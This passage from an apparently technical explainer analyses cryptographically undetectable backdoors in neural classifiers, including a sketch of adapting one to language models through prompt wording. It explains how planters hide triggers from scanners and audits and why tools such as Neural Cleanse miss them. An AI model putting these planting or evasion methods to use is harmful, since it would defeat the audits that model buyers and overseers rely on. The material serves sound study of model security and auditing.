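Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a backdoor for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Each unit computes ReLU(⟨g, x⟩) with Gaussian weights g, and the network approves an input if the average over all units exceeds a threshold. Training sets only the threshold.

The planter gives the weights a variance of 1 + θ instead of 1 along a secret unit vector ν with few non-zero entries. Adding λν to an input x spreads out the values of ⟨g, x⟩ across the weight vectors g. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so a wider spread raises the average output. For an input of length 1, that average is normally about 0.40, and adding λν with θ = 0.75 and λ = 2 raises it to about 1.13. The backdoor can therefore turn a refusal into an approval but not the reverse. The edit's l0 size is the number of non-zero entries in ν, and its l2 size is λ, which must exceed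 1/θ.

Finding ν is an instance of sparse principal component analysis, the search for a direction that has unusually high variance and few non-zero entries. Its difficulty depends on the planted clique conjecture, which concerns random graphs where each pair of points is linked with probability 1/2. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can tell such a graph from one in which every pair within a hidden group has also been linked, if the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of points.

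Spectral tests fail here for a different reason than with the pancakes. The variance is higher along ν, but if the network has as many hidden units as inputs, purely random weights have a variance of up to about 4 in some direction by chance, so the variance of 1.75 along ν does not stand out.

The parameter range that Goldwasser and colleagues state nevertheless appears to include backdoors that are easy to find. For example, with a million inputs, a million hidden units, a key spread evenly over 100 positions, and θ = 0.75, the weights at those positions have a variance of 1.0075, which exceeds 1 by about five times the sampling error. A bank that measured the variance separately at each position would find the key. Spreading the key over many more positions, well above the square root of the number of inputs, would defeat this check but make the edit less sparse.

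The honest network is also a poor classifier, because its average depends almost entirely on the length of the input. Tripling every number in the example above changes the input by the same l2 distance as the key does, and it raises the average to 1.20 without any secret. This version is best read as evidence that the approach does not depend on cosines. Bogdanov and colleagues cite 2026 work that applies sparse principal component analysis to pre-trained image classifiers.

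### What a working version measured

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, published in September 2026, tested the cosine construction using only standard numerical software. The main experiment used 64 inputs, 1,200 hidden units and a key with ten non-zero entries.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the clean model | 68.4% |
| Accuracy of the backdoored model | 68.8% |
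| Predictions reversed by the real key | 86.9% |
| Predictions reversed by a random fake key | 48.9% |
| Predictions reversed by the real key, with thinner layers | 99.8–99.9% |

The first version fell short of the theorem because its layers were too thick, which left large errors in the features. Thinner layers fixed this. The fake key still reversed about half of the predictions.

A shift in a random direction changes the prediction about half the time, which suggests that the new prediction is already unrelated to the old one. The real key makes the change nearly certain, but the clean model is hardly robust at this distance. Bogdanov and colleagues make a stronger point, credited to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, that someone without the key can efficiently outperform the person who planted this backdoor.

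Six tests compared the backdoored model with a clean one. Three examined the weights, one of them for spectral outliers, and three compared the models' behaviour on held-out inputs. None found a significant difference at the 5% level. Further comparisons varied the input size, the number of units and the share of inputs in the key, from 8% to 50%. The backdoor did not become easier to detect as that share grew.

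The same tests found no significant difference between two clean models. This shows only that the tests did not raise a false alarm, though the paper treats it as evidence that they were powerful enough. Measuring their power would require running them on a backdoor known to be detectable.

The largest model had 128 inputs, and the largest key had 40 non-zero entries. According to the paper, these sizes were chosen for convenience and were not shown to make the keys hard to find. A test designed for lattice problems would probably succeed at this scale. The experiments do show that ordinary programming skills are enough to build the mechanism and that generic statistical checks can miss it.

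### Obfuscating the whole network

Both of these backdoors are limited to networks with one hidden layer of random weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to networks of any depth by redefining an honest model as one that has also been obfuscated. In this setting, every seller, honest or not, obfuscates each network before delivering it.

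Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation makes this precise for Boolean circuits. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Cryptographers have constructed such obfuscators with security based on well-studied assumptions, though Bogdanov and colleagues describe the backdoors built on them as far from practical.

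Goldwasser and colleagues had considered obfuscation and thought that using it naively would not give white-box undetectability. The guarantee of obfuscation applies only to circuits that agree on every input, and a backdoored circuit differs from an honest one on exactly the inputs that trigger the backdoor.

Kalavasis and colleagues got around this with a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. The planter chooses a secret λ-bit seed and stores the resulting 2λ-bit string in the circuit. The backdoor activates only if the input contains a seed that generates the stored string.

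Suppose we replace the stored string with a truly random one, a change no efficient test can detect. There are only 2^λ seeds but 2^(2λ) possible strings, so the chance that any seed generates the random string is at most 2^(−λ). So almost certainly no input can open the backdoor, and the circuit agrees with the honest one everywhere. The obfuscation guarantee now applies, and no efficient test can distinguish these two circuits. The original backdoored circuit is therefore also indistinguishable from the honest one.

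A seed alone would be easy to copy, since every backdoored input contains it. The circuit therefore also requires a digital signature on the most significant bits of the input. The planter hides the seed and the signature in the least significant bits, much as in the signature backdoor. If the inputs have enough digits, the planter can make the edit arbitrarily small in l-infinity and bring the model's score arbitrarily close to a target value fixed in advance.

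The resulting backdoor is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues had left open whether a backdoor could be both under natural training procedures. Kalavasis and colleagues also adapt the backdoor to language models by hiding the seed in the wording of a prompt. This version has no signature, because text has no obvious equivalent of least significant bits.

### The price of obfuscation

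This answers the open question only if the honest procedure is natural. In that procedure, an honest seller must train a network, convert it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscate the circuit, and convert the result back into a network. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that sellers have reasons to do this, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. Bogdanov and colleagues consider these honest models contrived because each must also contain an obfuscated circuit.

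If the bank ordered an ordinary network and received an obfuscated one, it would know that something was wrong, and the proof does not rule that out. If it agreed to obfuscation, it gave up most of the benefit of seeing the weights, since Kalavasis and colleagues describe obfuscation as reducing white-box access to roughly black-box access. Their result is a reason not to accept obfuscated models from untrusted sellers, but it does not show that someone can hide a backdoor in an ordinary deep network.

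### Whether the honest obfuscated models are robust

Some of the honest models in the main theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues are robust. The theorem doesn't state this, but it follows from the error bounds for the conversions. The theorem starts from a trained network f that outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the label depends on whether the score is above 1/2. The network must be L-Lipschitz, meaning that a change to the input of l-infinity size r changes the score by at most L × r.

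If each input number has k bits, converting the network into a circuit changes the score by at most L/2^k. Converting the circuit back adds at most 6L/2^k, and obfuscation adds nothing because it preserves the function exactly. The honest obfuscated network is therefore robust at an input x at l-infinity radius r whenever

|f(x) − 1/2| > L × r + 7L/2^k

Suppose L = 10, k = 32 and an applicant is refused with a score of 0.2. The last term is negligible, so no edit smaller than about 0.03 can get the honest model to approve this applicant. In a backdoored model that targets approval, whoever planted the backdoor can get the applicant approved with a far smaller edit. No efficient test can tell the two models apart, even though the honest model is provably robust at this input and the backdoored one is not.

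The bank cannot use this bound to check a delivered model, because the bound depends on L and the original network f, and obfuscation hides both. Ordinary training does nothing to keep L small, and the theorem allows very large values of L because the time needed to plant the backdoor grows only with log L. The honest model can be proved robust only if its trainer deliberately kept L low.

### The constructions compared

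The table includes the statistically undetectable backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, although its key produces inputs that are far apart but have nearly identical outputs, rather than adversarial examples.

| Construction | Models | What the auditor may use | Assumption behind undetectability | Replicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier | Queries | One-way functions exist | No |
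| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer of random cosines | All weights | Worst-case lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers | Yes |
| Random ReLUs (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer of random ReLUs and a trained threshold | All weights | Planted clique conjecture, for suitable parameters | Yes |
| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Any trained network, if honest sellers also obfuscate | All weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | No |
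| Statistically undetectable (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks with a random compressing first layer and well-behaved later layers | All weights and unlimited computing | None | Yes |

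## Whether no adversarial example exists or none can be found

Suppose Snoogle assures the bank that its loan classifier is robust. This could mean that no adversarial example exists within the radius, which is what a certificate establishes. It could also mean that adversarial examples exist but nobody can find one with a feasible amount of computing. Cryptography relies on the second kind of claim. A short key cannot protect a long message from an attacker with unlimited computing power, but people use short keys every day because no real attacker has that much.

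Work on certified robustness has aimed to guarantee that no adversarial example exists, which can slow inference or lower accuracy, as *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) asked whether a guarantee that none can be found might be achievable where the first guarantee is not.

### Robustness that depends on a hard problem

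Garg and colleagues define computational robustness through a game. A challenger trains a classifier, draws a fresh labelled example and gives it to an attacker, who can query the classifier and draw more examples. The attacker may change up to b positions of the input and wins if the classifier returns a wrong label. The classifier can also return a special symbol to flag an input as tampered with, and the attacker loses if it flags an input they edited. The classifier is computationally robust with risk R if no efficient attacker wins with probability more than negligibly above R.

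Their construction starts from any classifier, even one with adversarial examples almost everywhere. They change the task so that every input carries a digital signature on its content, and the classifier flags any input whose signature is invalid. An attacker who edits the content needs a new signature and cannot forge one. But with unlimited computing power, the attacker could try every possible signature until one worked, and the edit would still be small because signatures are short.

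Each input also contains its own verification key, so the classifier needs no outside information to check the signature. An attacker might try to substitute a different key and sign with that. Garg and colleagues prevent this by encoding the key with an error-correcting code, which lets the classifier recover the original key unless the attacker changes a sizeable fraction of the input.

Suppose the original classifier errs on 2% of inputs, and changing ten bits can fool it on 90%. In the new task, an efficient attacker succeeds about 2% of the time, even when allowed to change a fixed fraction of the input. An attacker with unlimited computation succeeds at least 90% of the time by changing ten bits and the signature.

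This gap can exist only if some problems are computationally hard. Anyone can check a proposed adversarial example by measuring the edit and running the classifier. If attackers with unlimited computation succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones, on a task whose examples are easy to sample, then the task yields puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but infeasible to find. Such puzzles could not exist if P equalled NP.

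Garg and colleagues left open whether a natural task such as image classification can have this kind of robustness. In their own task, an honest party must sign each input at its source, as a camera might sign its photographs. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) contrasts their result with one by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, who identified settings where efficient attackers are as strong as computationally unlimited ones, so computational hardness does not help the defender.

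### Who holds the signing key

Goldwasser and colleagues note that they use signatures to create adversarial examples, while Garg and colleagues use signatures to mitigate them. In Garg and colleagues' task, every ordinary input has a valid signature, and an attacker needs a new one. In Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor, ordinary inputs have no valid signature, and adding one overrides the classifier.

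A second construction by Garg and colleagues, for classifiers that must always return a label, comes even closer to a backdoor. Each input has n slots for signatures, and the classifier returns 1 if any slot holds a valid signature on the content and 0 otherwise. An efficient attacker almost never succeeds in changing the label. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge a signature, place it in a slot and turn a 0 into a 1. But anyone who generated an input's keys and kept the signing key could do the same without any search.

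A classifier with the signature backdoor can meet the computational standard of robustness. Suppose Snoogle starts with a classifier that has no adversarial examples within the radius and adds the signature check. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, every input then has an adversarial example, but no efficient algorithm without the key can find one for any input. Snoogle could truthfully promise the bank that no outsider can efficiently find an adversarial example. That promise wouldn't cover Snoogle, which holds the key and is the party the bank has most reason to fear.

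The definition permits this because it fixes the attacker before the challenger trains the classifier, so the attacker cannot have a randomly chosen key built in. Once Snoogle has delivered a classifier, there is a short, fast program that gets any application approved, and Snoogle has that program. Whether an adversarial example exists depends only on the classifier, the input and the radius, but whether someone can find it also depends on what they know.

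Computational robustness is still useful to a bank that trains its own classifier and worries only about attacks from its customers. Garg and colleagues suggest developing computational versions of certification, which might give better bounds for existing defences. They also note that anyone who can break a claim of computational robustness can prove it by winning the game that defines it. A dishonest trainer could also do this, but would have no reason to.

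### Distant inputs with nearly equal outputs

The statistically undetectable backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues also relies on inputs that exist but are hard to find, though it exploits a different weakness, which is that very different inputs can get the same output. The toy loan classifier, which computed 4 × income + 2 × savings − 5 × debt − 1, had this weakness too. Raising income by 0.5 and debt by 0.4 leaves its score unchanged, so two very different applicants can get the same score, which may be a sensible trade-off or a blind spot.

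An invariance-based adversarial example exploits such a blind spot by changing an input in a way that should matter but leaves the model's output the same or nearly so. The adversarial examples discussed so far do the opposite and change the label with an edit that should not matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image in two standard collections without changing a network's hidden activations.

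Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that invariance-based examples can lie inside a certified radius. They took a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87% at l-infinity radius 0.4 and edited digits by hand, within that radius, to make people read them as other digits. The classifier agreed with the human labels on only 12% of the edited images. The certificates were still correct, because they guarantee only that the classifier's label will not change, even when it should.

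A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one that always matches human judgement is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Bogdanov and colleagues use a definition that doesn't depend on human judgement, calling two distinct inputs δ-colliding if the model's outputs for them are within l2 distance δ.

### A planted vector in a compressing layer

Their result covers deep networks that meet three constraints:

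- The first layer multiplies the input by a random Gaussian matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. Training never changes this matrix.
- The rest of the network, g, is bi-Lipschitz. This means that the distance between two outputs of g is at least some fixed multiple of the distance between its inputs and at most some larger multiple.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values.

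Random compressing matrices are widely used because they roughly preserve distances. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees this for a large set of points if whoever chose the points had not seen the matrix. Someone who has seen it can easily find a vector that it sends to zero, as in the loan example. The third constraint prevents this, because the matrix no longer sends the vector to zero once its entries are rounded to small whole numbers.

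Good whole-number vectors still exist because there are so many candidates. For example, a matrix might have 10 rows and 100 columns, and the candidates might be vectors with 100 entries, each +1 or −1. The product of a row with such a vector is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 10. The chance that it lands within 0.02 of zero is about 0.16%, and the chance that all ten products do is about 1 in 10²⁸. But there are more than 10³⁰ such vectors, so a random matrix has about 140 that work, on average.

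*Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) compares the vectors that the matrix shrinks most with the best ones that efficient algorithms can find. For vectors with entries −1, 0 or 1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the matrix shrinks the best existing vector by a factor of 3^(n/m) but the best findable one by only √(n/m). For the 10 by 100 matrix, these factors are about 59,000 and 3. Part of the gap follows from standard lattice assumptions, and evidence about restricted classes of algorithms supports the rest.

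The planter avoids the search by choosing the vector first. It picks a random vector z of +1s and −1s, then draws Gaussian rows subject to the condition that their products with z are almost zero. The key works on every input x:

g(A(x + z)) = g(Ax + Az) ≈ g(Ax)

The second constraint keeps outsiders from finding collisions. Because g cannot bring distant points close together, any two inputs with close outputs must already be close after the first layer. An algorithm that finds such inputs would therefore solve the hard problem about A.

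### How close the two distributions are

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It limits how well any test can tell them apart, however much computation the test uses. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, for large m, the distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

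Their proof counts solutions. Let N(A) be the number of vectors of +1s and −1s that A sends close enough to zero. Choosing z first favours matrices with many solutions, because each solution gives the planter another way to arrive at the same matrix:

backdoored density of A = honest density of A × N(A) / E[N]

If every matrix had the same number of solutions, N, the two distributions would be identical. N varies, but E[N²] / E[N]² approaches 1 as m and n/m grow, so the difference between the distributions approaches zero.

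The remaining difference is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Fixing each row's product with z removes one direction of variation per row, so the squared weights sum to about mn − m on average instead of mn. This lowers the total by about √(m/(2n)) standard deviations, or about 0.4 for a matrix with 256 rows and 784 columns. If half of all models had the backdoor, a test based on this sum would classify about 58% of them correctly. An auditor with 55 backdoored models, each with its own key, could expect their combined total to be about three standard deviations too low.

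By contrast, efficient tests gain only a negligible advantage against the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues.

### Honest models have the same weakness

Let ε be the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models. Every backdoored model has a vector that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. Having such a vector is a property of the model, so its probability can differ by at most ε between the two distributions:

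Pr[an honest model has such a vector] ≥ 1 − ε

Nearly every honestly trained model therefore has the same weakness. Unlike an honest trainer, the planter knows where the weakness is, but does not create it.

This reasoning fails when a backdoor is hidden only because detecting it would take too much computation. Two kinds of model can be indistinguishable by any efficient test and still differ in a property that no efficient test can check. The honest and backdoored versions of Kalavasis and colleagues' obfuscated networks can differ in this way.

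The same inequality limits what a planter can do with ordinary adversarial examples. If a statistically undetectable backdoor could change the label of any input with a small edit, nearly every honestly trained model would also have an adversarial example for every input, so honest training would not produce robust models either. To remove robustness that honest training usually provides, a planter must therefore rely on the tester's limited computing power.

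Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use for the planted vector. A trainer could prove that it trained the model by revealing the vector, and anyone could check by comparing the model's outputs on zero and z. With a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer could prove this repeatedly without revealing the vector.

### What the key is worth

Backdoor strength measures the key holder's advantage over everyone else. Let δ₀ be a distance such that, for any input, the key holder can produce a partner whose output is within δ₀ of the input's own. Let δ₁ be a distance such that no efficient algorithm with all the weights but no key can find even one pair of inputs whose outputs are within δ₁ of each other, except with negligible probability. The strength is δ₁/δ₀, and the key is useful only if this ratio exceeds 1. The random Fourier feature backdoor has a strength below 1.

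Theorem 7 of Bogdanov and colleagues gives a lower bound for networks of depth d that use leaky ReLUs, units that multiply negative inputs by a small slope s instead of setting them to zero. No later weight matrix may stretch one direction more than κ times as much as another. Under standard lattice assumptions, and for any constant c above zero, the strength is at least a constant times

s^d × 2^(n/m) / (√n × m^(1/2 + c) × κ^(d−1))

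The compression contributes the exponential term, and each extra layer can reduce the strength by a factor of κ/s, which is at least 100 at the usual slope of 0.01. For a photograph with 150,528 values, a first layer that compresses it to 388, and ten layers with κ = 1, the strength is around 10⁹³, ignoring constants. The proof assumes precision that grows with n, but ordinary 32-bit numbers have only about seven significant digits, so rounding would make the real figure far smaller.

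In experiments on a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, three algorithms searched for a vector that the matrix would map as close to zero as the planted one. The matrix mapped the planted vector to within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of zero, and the best vector the algorithms found to within 0.03 to 0.13. The key therefore gave a result 200 to 400 million times closer to zero than the searches did.

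These experiments go beyond what the theorem covers. An honestly generated matrix of this size almost certainly has no vector of +1s and −1s nearly as good as the planted one, so a tester with unlimited computing power could recognise the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it plausible that no efficient test could, but they have not proved it.

### A demonstration on pictures of clothing

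Bogdanov and colleagues also planted a vector in a deep network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey images of clothing in ten categories. The first layer compressed 784 pixel values to 256. The network returned an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image for other programs to use. A linear classifier using these embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the constraints did not prevent useful learning.

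The planted vector changes each pixel by one grey level out of 255, too little to see. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore reduced the contrast of the images, to keep the pixel values in range, and added a scaled-up version of the vector. This lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%. The embedding of an ankle boot picture was much closer to that of its edited version than to that of another ankle boot, by orders of magnitude in some settings.

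The theorem gives little assurance at this size. With n/m at about 3, the strength formula gives roughly 0.02, and the later layers reduce that further. This is only a rough guide because the constant is unknown. Bogdanov and colleagues left the exact total variation distance for future work.

The harm the key does depends on what the embeddings are used for. The planted vector is a random pattern, so adding it to a picture of a boot makes the picture noisy but doesn't turn the boot into a bag. A clothing classifier that still labels the picture a boot is therefore correct, but a system that compares embeddings to check whether someone has altered a picture would miss the change.

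The demonstration used embeddings because a final layer with only ten outputs would probably require compression in the later layers, which the second constraint forbids. The key would still produce nearly equal scores in such a classifier, but it would give its holder little advantage if only the labels mattered, because anyone can find two different pictures with the same label.

### What a Lipschitz bound leaves open

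The 11r figure for the toy loan classifier was a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast the output can change. It proved robustness wherever the score was more than 11r from the threshold. Such a certificate remains valid in a model with the planted vector. The planter also depends on a Lipschitz bound for the later layers, because it keeps a tiny difference after the first layer from growing into a large one.

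Ruling out collisions would require a lower bound on the distance between the outputs for any two distinct inputs. The later layers have such a bound, but the compressing first layer maps some distinct inputs to nearly the same point. In nearly every model of this class, honest or backdoored, no lower bound above δ₀ holds, so no sound verifier could certify one.

Making a model more stable can also make it miss more of the changes that matter. Tramèr and colleagues tested several digit classifiers and found that those more robust to small edits disagreed with people more often when an edit had changed the digit.

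## What testing and scanning can show about an untrusted model

Like most buyers, a bank that doubts Snoogle's robustness claim would probably start by testing the classifier on sample applications, attacking it, or scanning it for backdoors, rather than by asking for a proof. These are empirical audits, which judge robustness without proving it. A clean result provides some evidence, but often much less than the bank hopes.

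### What a random sample bounds

Suppose a classifier fails on a share p of the inputs in some population. The chance that N independent random inputs include no failure is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when

p ≈ 3/N

If the bank tests 10,000 random applications and sees no failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. This bound doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it holds even if Snoogle built in a backdoor. However, it still allows about 300 failures among a million applicants, and it covers only applicants who arrive at random.

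The inputs from Snoogle's customers are not a random sample. In the checksum backdoor, ordinary inputs pass the checksum by accident at an average rate of 2⁻ⁿ. At n = 128, the bank would need about 10³⁹ tests to bring the 3/N bound down to that rate. The classifier would almost never fail on unedited inputs, even though every input would have an adversarial example.

The bank could also take one application and try random edits within the radius. In the toy loan classifier, about one random edit in 1,900 turned a refusal into an approval at l-infinity radius 0.01. A tester who tried 1,000 random edits would find no adversarial example 59% of the time. After finding none, the tester could correctly conclude that fewer than 0.3% of edits change the decision. But robustness at an input requires that no edit within the radius changes the decision, and a finite sample from a continuous range cannot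 establish that.

### Why queries alone never amount to a proof

This limit exists even without cryptography. Suppose the bank queries a robust classifier at many points around an input and always gets the same label. Another classifier could give that label at all of those points but a different one at a nearby point the bank did not try. The bank would get identical results from both, although the second classifier is not robust.

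Testing every point around an input is rarely possible. If each colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3^150,528 possible images, a number with more than 71,000 digits. If someone planted a backdoor by changing the model's label for one of these images, chosen at random, a bank would have almost no chance of finding it with any number of queries it could make.

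Queries can contribute to a proof if the bank also knows how the classifier behaves between the queried inputs. For the toy loan classifier, a single query that returned a score of −0.10 was enough, because the weights limit any change in the score to 11r. A bank without the weights would have to trust Snoogle's claim about such a limit.

Without cryptography, the weights would also help the bank search, because the exception has to be stored somewhere in the network and an expert might find it there, as with the checksum backdoor. Cryptography keeps the search infeasible for an auditor without the key, even one who has all the weights and knows exactly how the backdoor works.

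Goldwasser and colleagues contrast cryptographic backdoors with earlier research, in which one group would announce a stealthier backdoor and another would announce a better detector. A better detector of the same kind does not help against a cryptographic backdoor unless it solves the hard computational problem the backdoor relies on.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

Attack suites search more effectively than random sampling. Most of their attacks use the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each input number would reduce the classifier's score for the correct label. The attack moves the input a small step in the direction that reduces the score, pulls it back if it has left the radius, and repeats. Researchers then report "robust accuracy", the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly both before and after the attack. This figure can overstate robustness,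 because a better attack could lower it.

Many early defences made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Stronger attacks then broke these defences, as *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein responded with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. One relies only on queries, so it does not need a useful gradient. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and measured lower robustness than earlier tests had in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

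*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is still the standard tool behind RobustBench, a widely used public benchmark. Evaluations still sometimes overestimate robustness, though. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that robustness scores are particularly sensitive to an attack's settings and implementation. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines how rounding errors in the gradient can make an attack fail where a more careful one would succeed. *Auto-ART* adds that even TRADES, a well-established training method, can hide gradients under some settings.

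AutoAttack, the standard suite of attacks, can overstate a defence's robustness. One type of defence gives every real class a dummy twin, trains the network to assign attacked images to the twin of the correct class, and then maps the twin back to the correct label. AutoAttack works by pushing the correct class's score below that of another class. The easiest other class to reach is usually the twin, so the attack appears to make progress while the final label stays correct. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack that lowers the scores of the correct class and its twin together. On CIFAR-10 at l-infinity radius 8/255, it reduced the measured robustness of a leading defence of this type from 58.61% to 29.52%.

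Neither AutoAttack's 58.61% figure nor the 29.52% from Yu and colleagues' own attack is certified in the strict sense, although they write at one point that AutoAttack "certifies" its figure.

Nobody had planted anything in that network. With a planter, the gap between the score and the truth can be total. Consider the network with certified training that Melis and colleagues tested, which withstood a suite of attacks on 68.39% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2/255. If Snoogle added a signature check to it, every image would have an adversarial example within 1/255, so the true figure would be zero. No efficient attack could find those examples, even with the weights, so the suite would still report about 68%. (This assumes that the check handles fractional pixel values safely.)

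The same holds for any white-box undetectable backdoor, because an attack suite is itself an efficient test.

### What scanners look for

A backdoor scanner examines a finished model for signs of tampering. Neural Cleanse, one of the best known, searches for the smallest edit that makes the model assign images to each class. It flags the model if one class needs a much smaller edit than the others, which suggests that someone planted a shortcut to that class. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) explains that Neural Cleanse works well when the trigger is a small patch but can miss triggers that spread across the whole image. FeatureRE responds to that weakness by searching the network's internal activations instead, and UNICORN searches both the image and the activations.

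Each scanner depends on an assumption about what backdoors look like. Neural Cleanse assumes that one edit works on many inputs, but the signature backdoor needs a different edit for each input. The random Fourier feature backdoor uses the same edit for every input, so a scanner could in principle look for that edit, but finding it means solving the lattice problem.

### Two attempts on ordinary image classifiers

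Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box backdoors need a layer of random weights, which ordinary image classifiers do not have. Two papers from May 2026 describe attempts to extend the idea to these classifiers.

Choudhary and colleagues took trained classifiers and altered only their last layers, hiding a sparse signal under random noise. They tested a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on three image datasets (CIFAR-10, house numbers and traffic signs). They used ten random seeds for each combination, producing 90 backdoored models. Adding a fixed pattern to an image made the models assign it to the planter's chosen class 61% to almost 100% of the time, depending on the architecture and dataset.

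They ran three scanners on the backdoored models and on 90 clean ones. Adding up their results over all nine combinations gives the following totals:

| Scanner | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE did no better than guessing. UNICORN did somewhat better, and in the traffic-sign tests it flagged five of ten backdoored transformers and none of the clean ones. Choudhary and colleagues summarise the results as an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. They ignore the sign of each difference, so with only ten models per group, even a scanner that guessed at random would score above zero.

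Simply measuring accuracy might have worked better than all three scanners. The backdoor lowered the transformers' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, but it lowered the other two networks' accuracy by between 5.9 and 9.1 points. Clean ResNet-18 models got 94.3% of the house numbers right, with little variation between seeds, while the backdoored ones averaged 85.2%. A bank that knew what accuracy to expect could probably have picked out many of the backdoored models this way.

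This does not contradict the paper's main theorem, which rules out any efficient test with a constant advantage, assuming that sparse principal component analysis is hard. The theorem describes what happens as layers grow indefinitely, and it requires the hidden signal to stay below a limit of roughly k, the number of non-zero entries in the hidden direction, times a factor that was below 1 for the layers tested. The signals in the experiments were 128 to 1,164 times k. Choudhary and colleagues reply that this ratio did not rise with layer size, which they consider compatible with the theorem. Taken at face value, though, the limit would allow the weakest ResNet-18 signal, with ten classes, only in a layer whose width has about 760,000 digits. The theorem therefore offers no assurance about the models they tested.

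The theorem compares backdoored models with clean copies of the original classifiers that have the same kind of random noise added to their weights, rather than with the originals themselves. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this comparison is fair because the noise hardly affects behaviour. The noisy copies agreed with the originals on 97% to almost 100% of test images, so a scanner that flagged them would raise a false alarm. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that training does not naturally produce such weights. As with obfuscation, if honest sellers do not add noise, a bank could reject every model that showed signs of it. The theorem does not establish whether the bank could recognise the noise.

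Eggen and colleagues avoid adding noise by strengthening a direction that the network already uses to tell two classes apart. They tested a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three collections of medical images, with 16 pairs of source and target classes. The trigger moved 85% to 100% of source images to the target class. Accuracy fell by at most 3 points for the transformers and 9 for the ResNets.

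Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 cases. Another scanner, SmoothInv, tries to reconstruct the trigger from a single image, but it also found effective triggers for classes the backdoor did not target, so it could not reliably identify the target class. Eggen and colleagues then tried to disable the backdoors by pruning the networks, clipping large weights or adding noise to the weights, stopping before accuracy fell by more than 5 points. The trigger still worked on 35% to 100% of source images.

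These are measurements against particular defences. Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that no practical test can detect their backdoor, and they limit the conjecture to testers who cannot train clean models for comparison. They also accept that a strong tester could estimate their secret direction, which is not random.

The clean models in their study were often fragile too. The trigger for turning cars into trucks worked on 95% of inputs to the backdoored transformers and 91% of inputs to the clean ones, so the backdoor added little in that case. The edits can also be larger than robustness claims usually cover. Choudhary and colleagues let each colour value change by up to 24/255, three times the common test radius of 8/255. A certificate at 8/255 could therefore be correct even for a model with such a backdoor.

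Together, the two papers give good evidence that popular scanners miss backdoors that the scanners' designers did not anticipate. Neither paper proves that an attacker can hide a backdoor in an ordinary deep classifier from every efficient test.

### What an audit can settle

Audits are still worth doing, because most of the backdoors that researchers have built are not cryptographic, and many leave traces. Spectral tests can detect many backdoors that come from poisoned data, and Neural Cleanse works well on patch triggers.

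An audit produces its strongest evidence when it finds an adversarial example, because anyone can check the example and nothing the seller says about the model's training can change the result. A single example refutes a claim that the model is robust at that input, even if a verifier has certified the claim. This is why SoundnessBench, a benchmark for verifiers, contains models with planted adversarial examples.

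A scanner's alarm is much weaker evidence, because Neural Cleanse flagged about a third of the clean models in Choudhary and colleagues' tests. An alarm gives the bank a reason to investigate or find another supplier, but it does not by itself show that any input makes the classifier fail.

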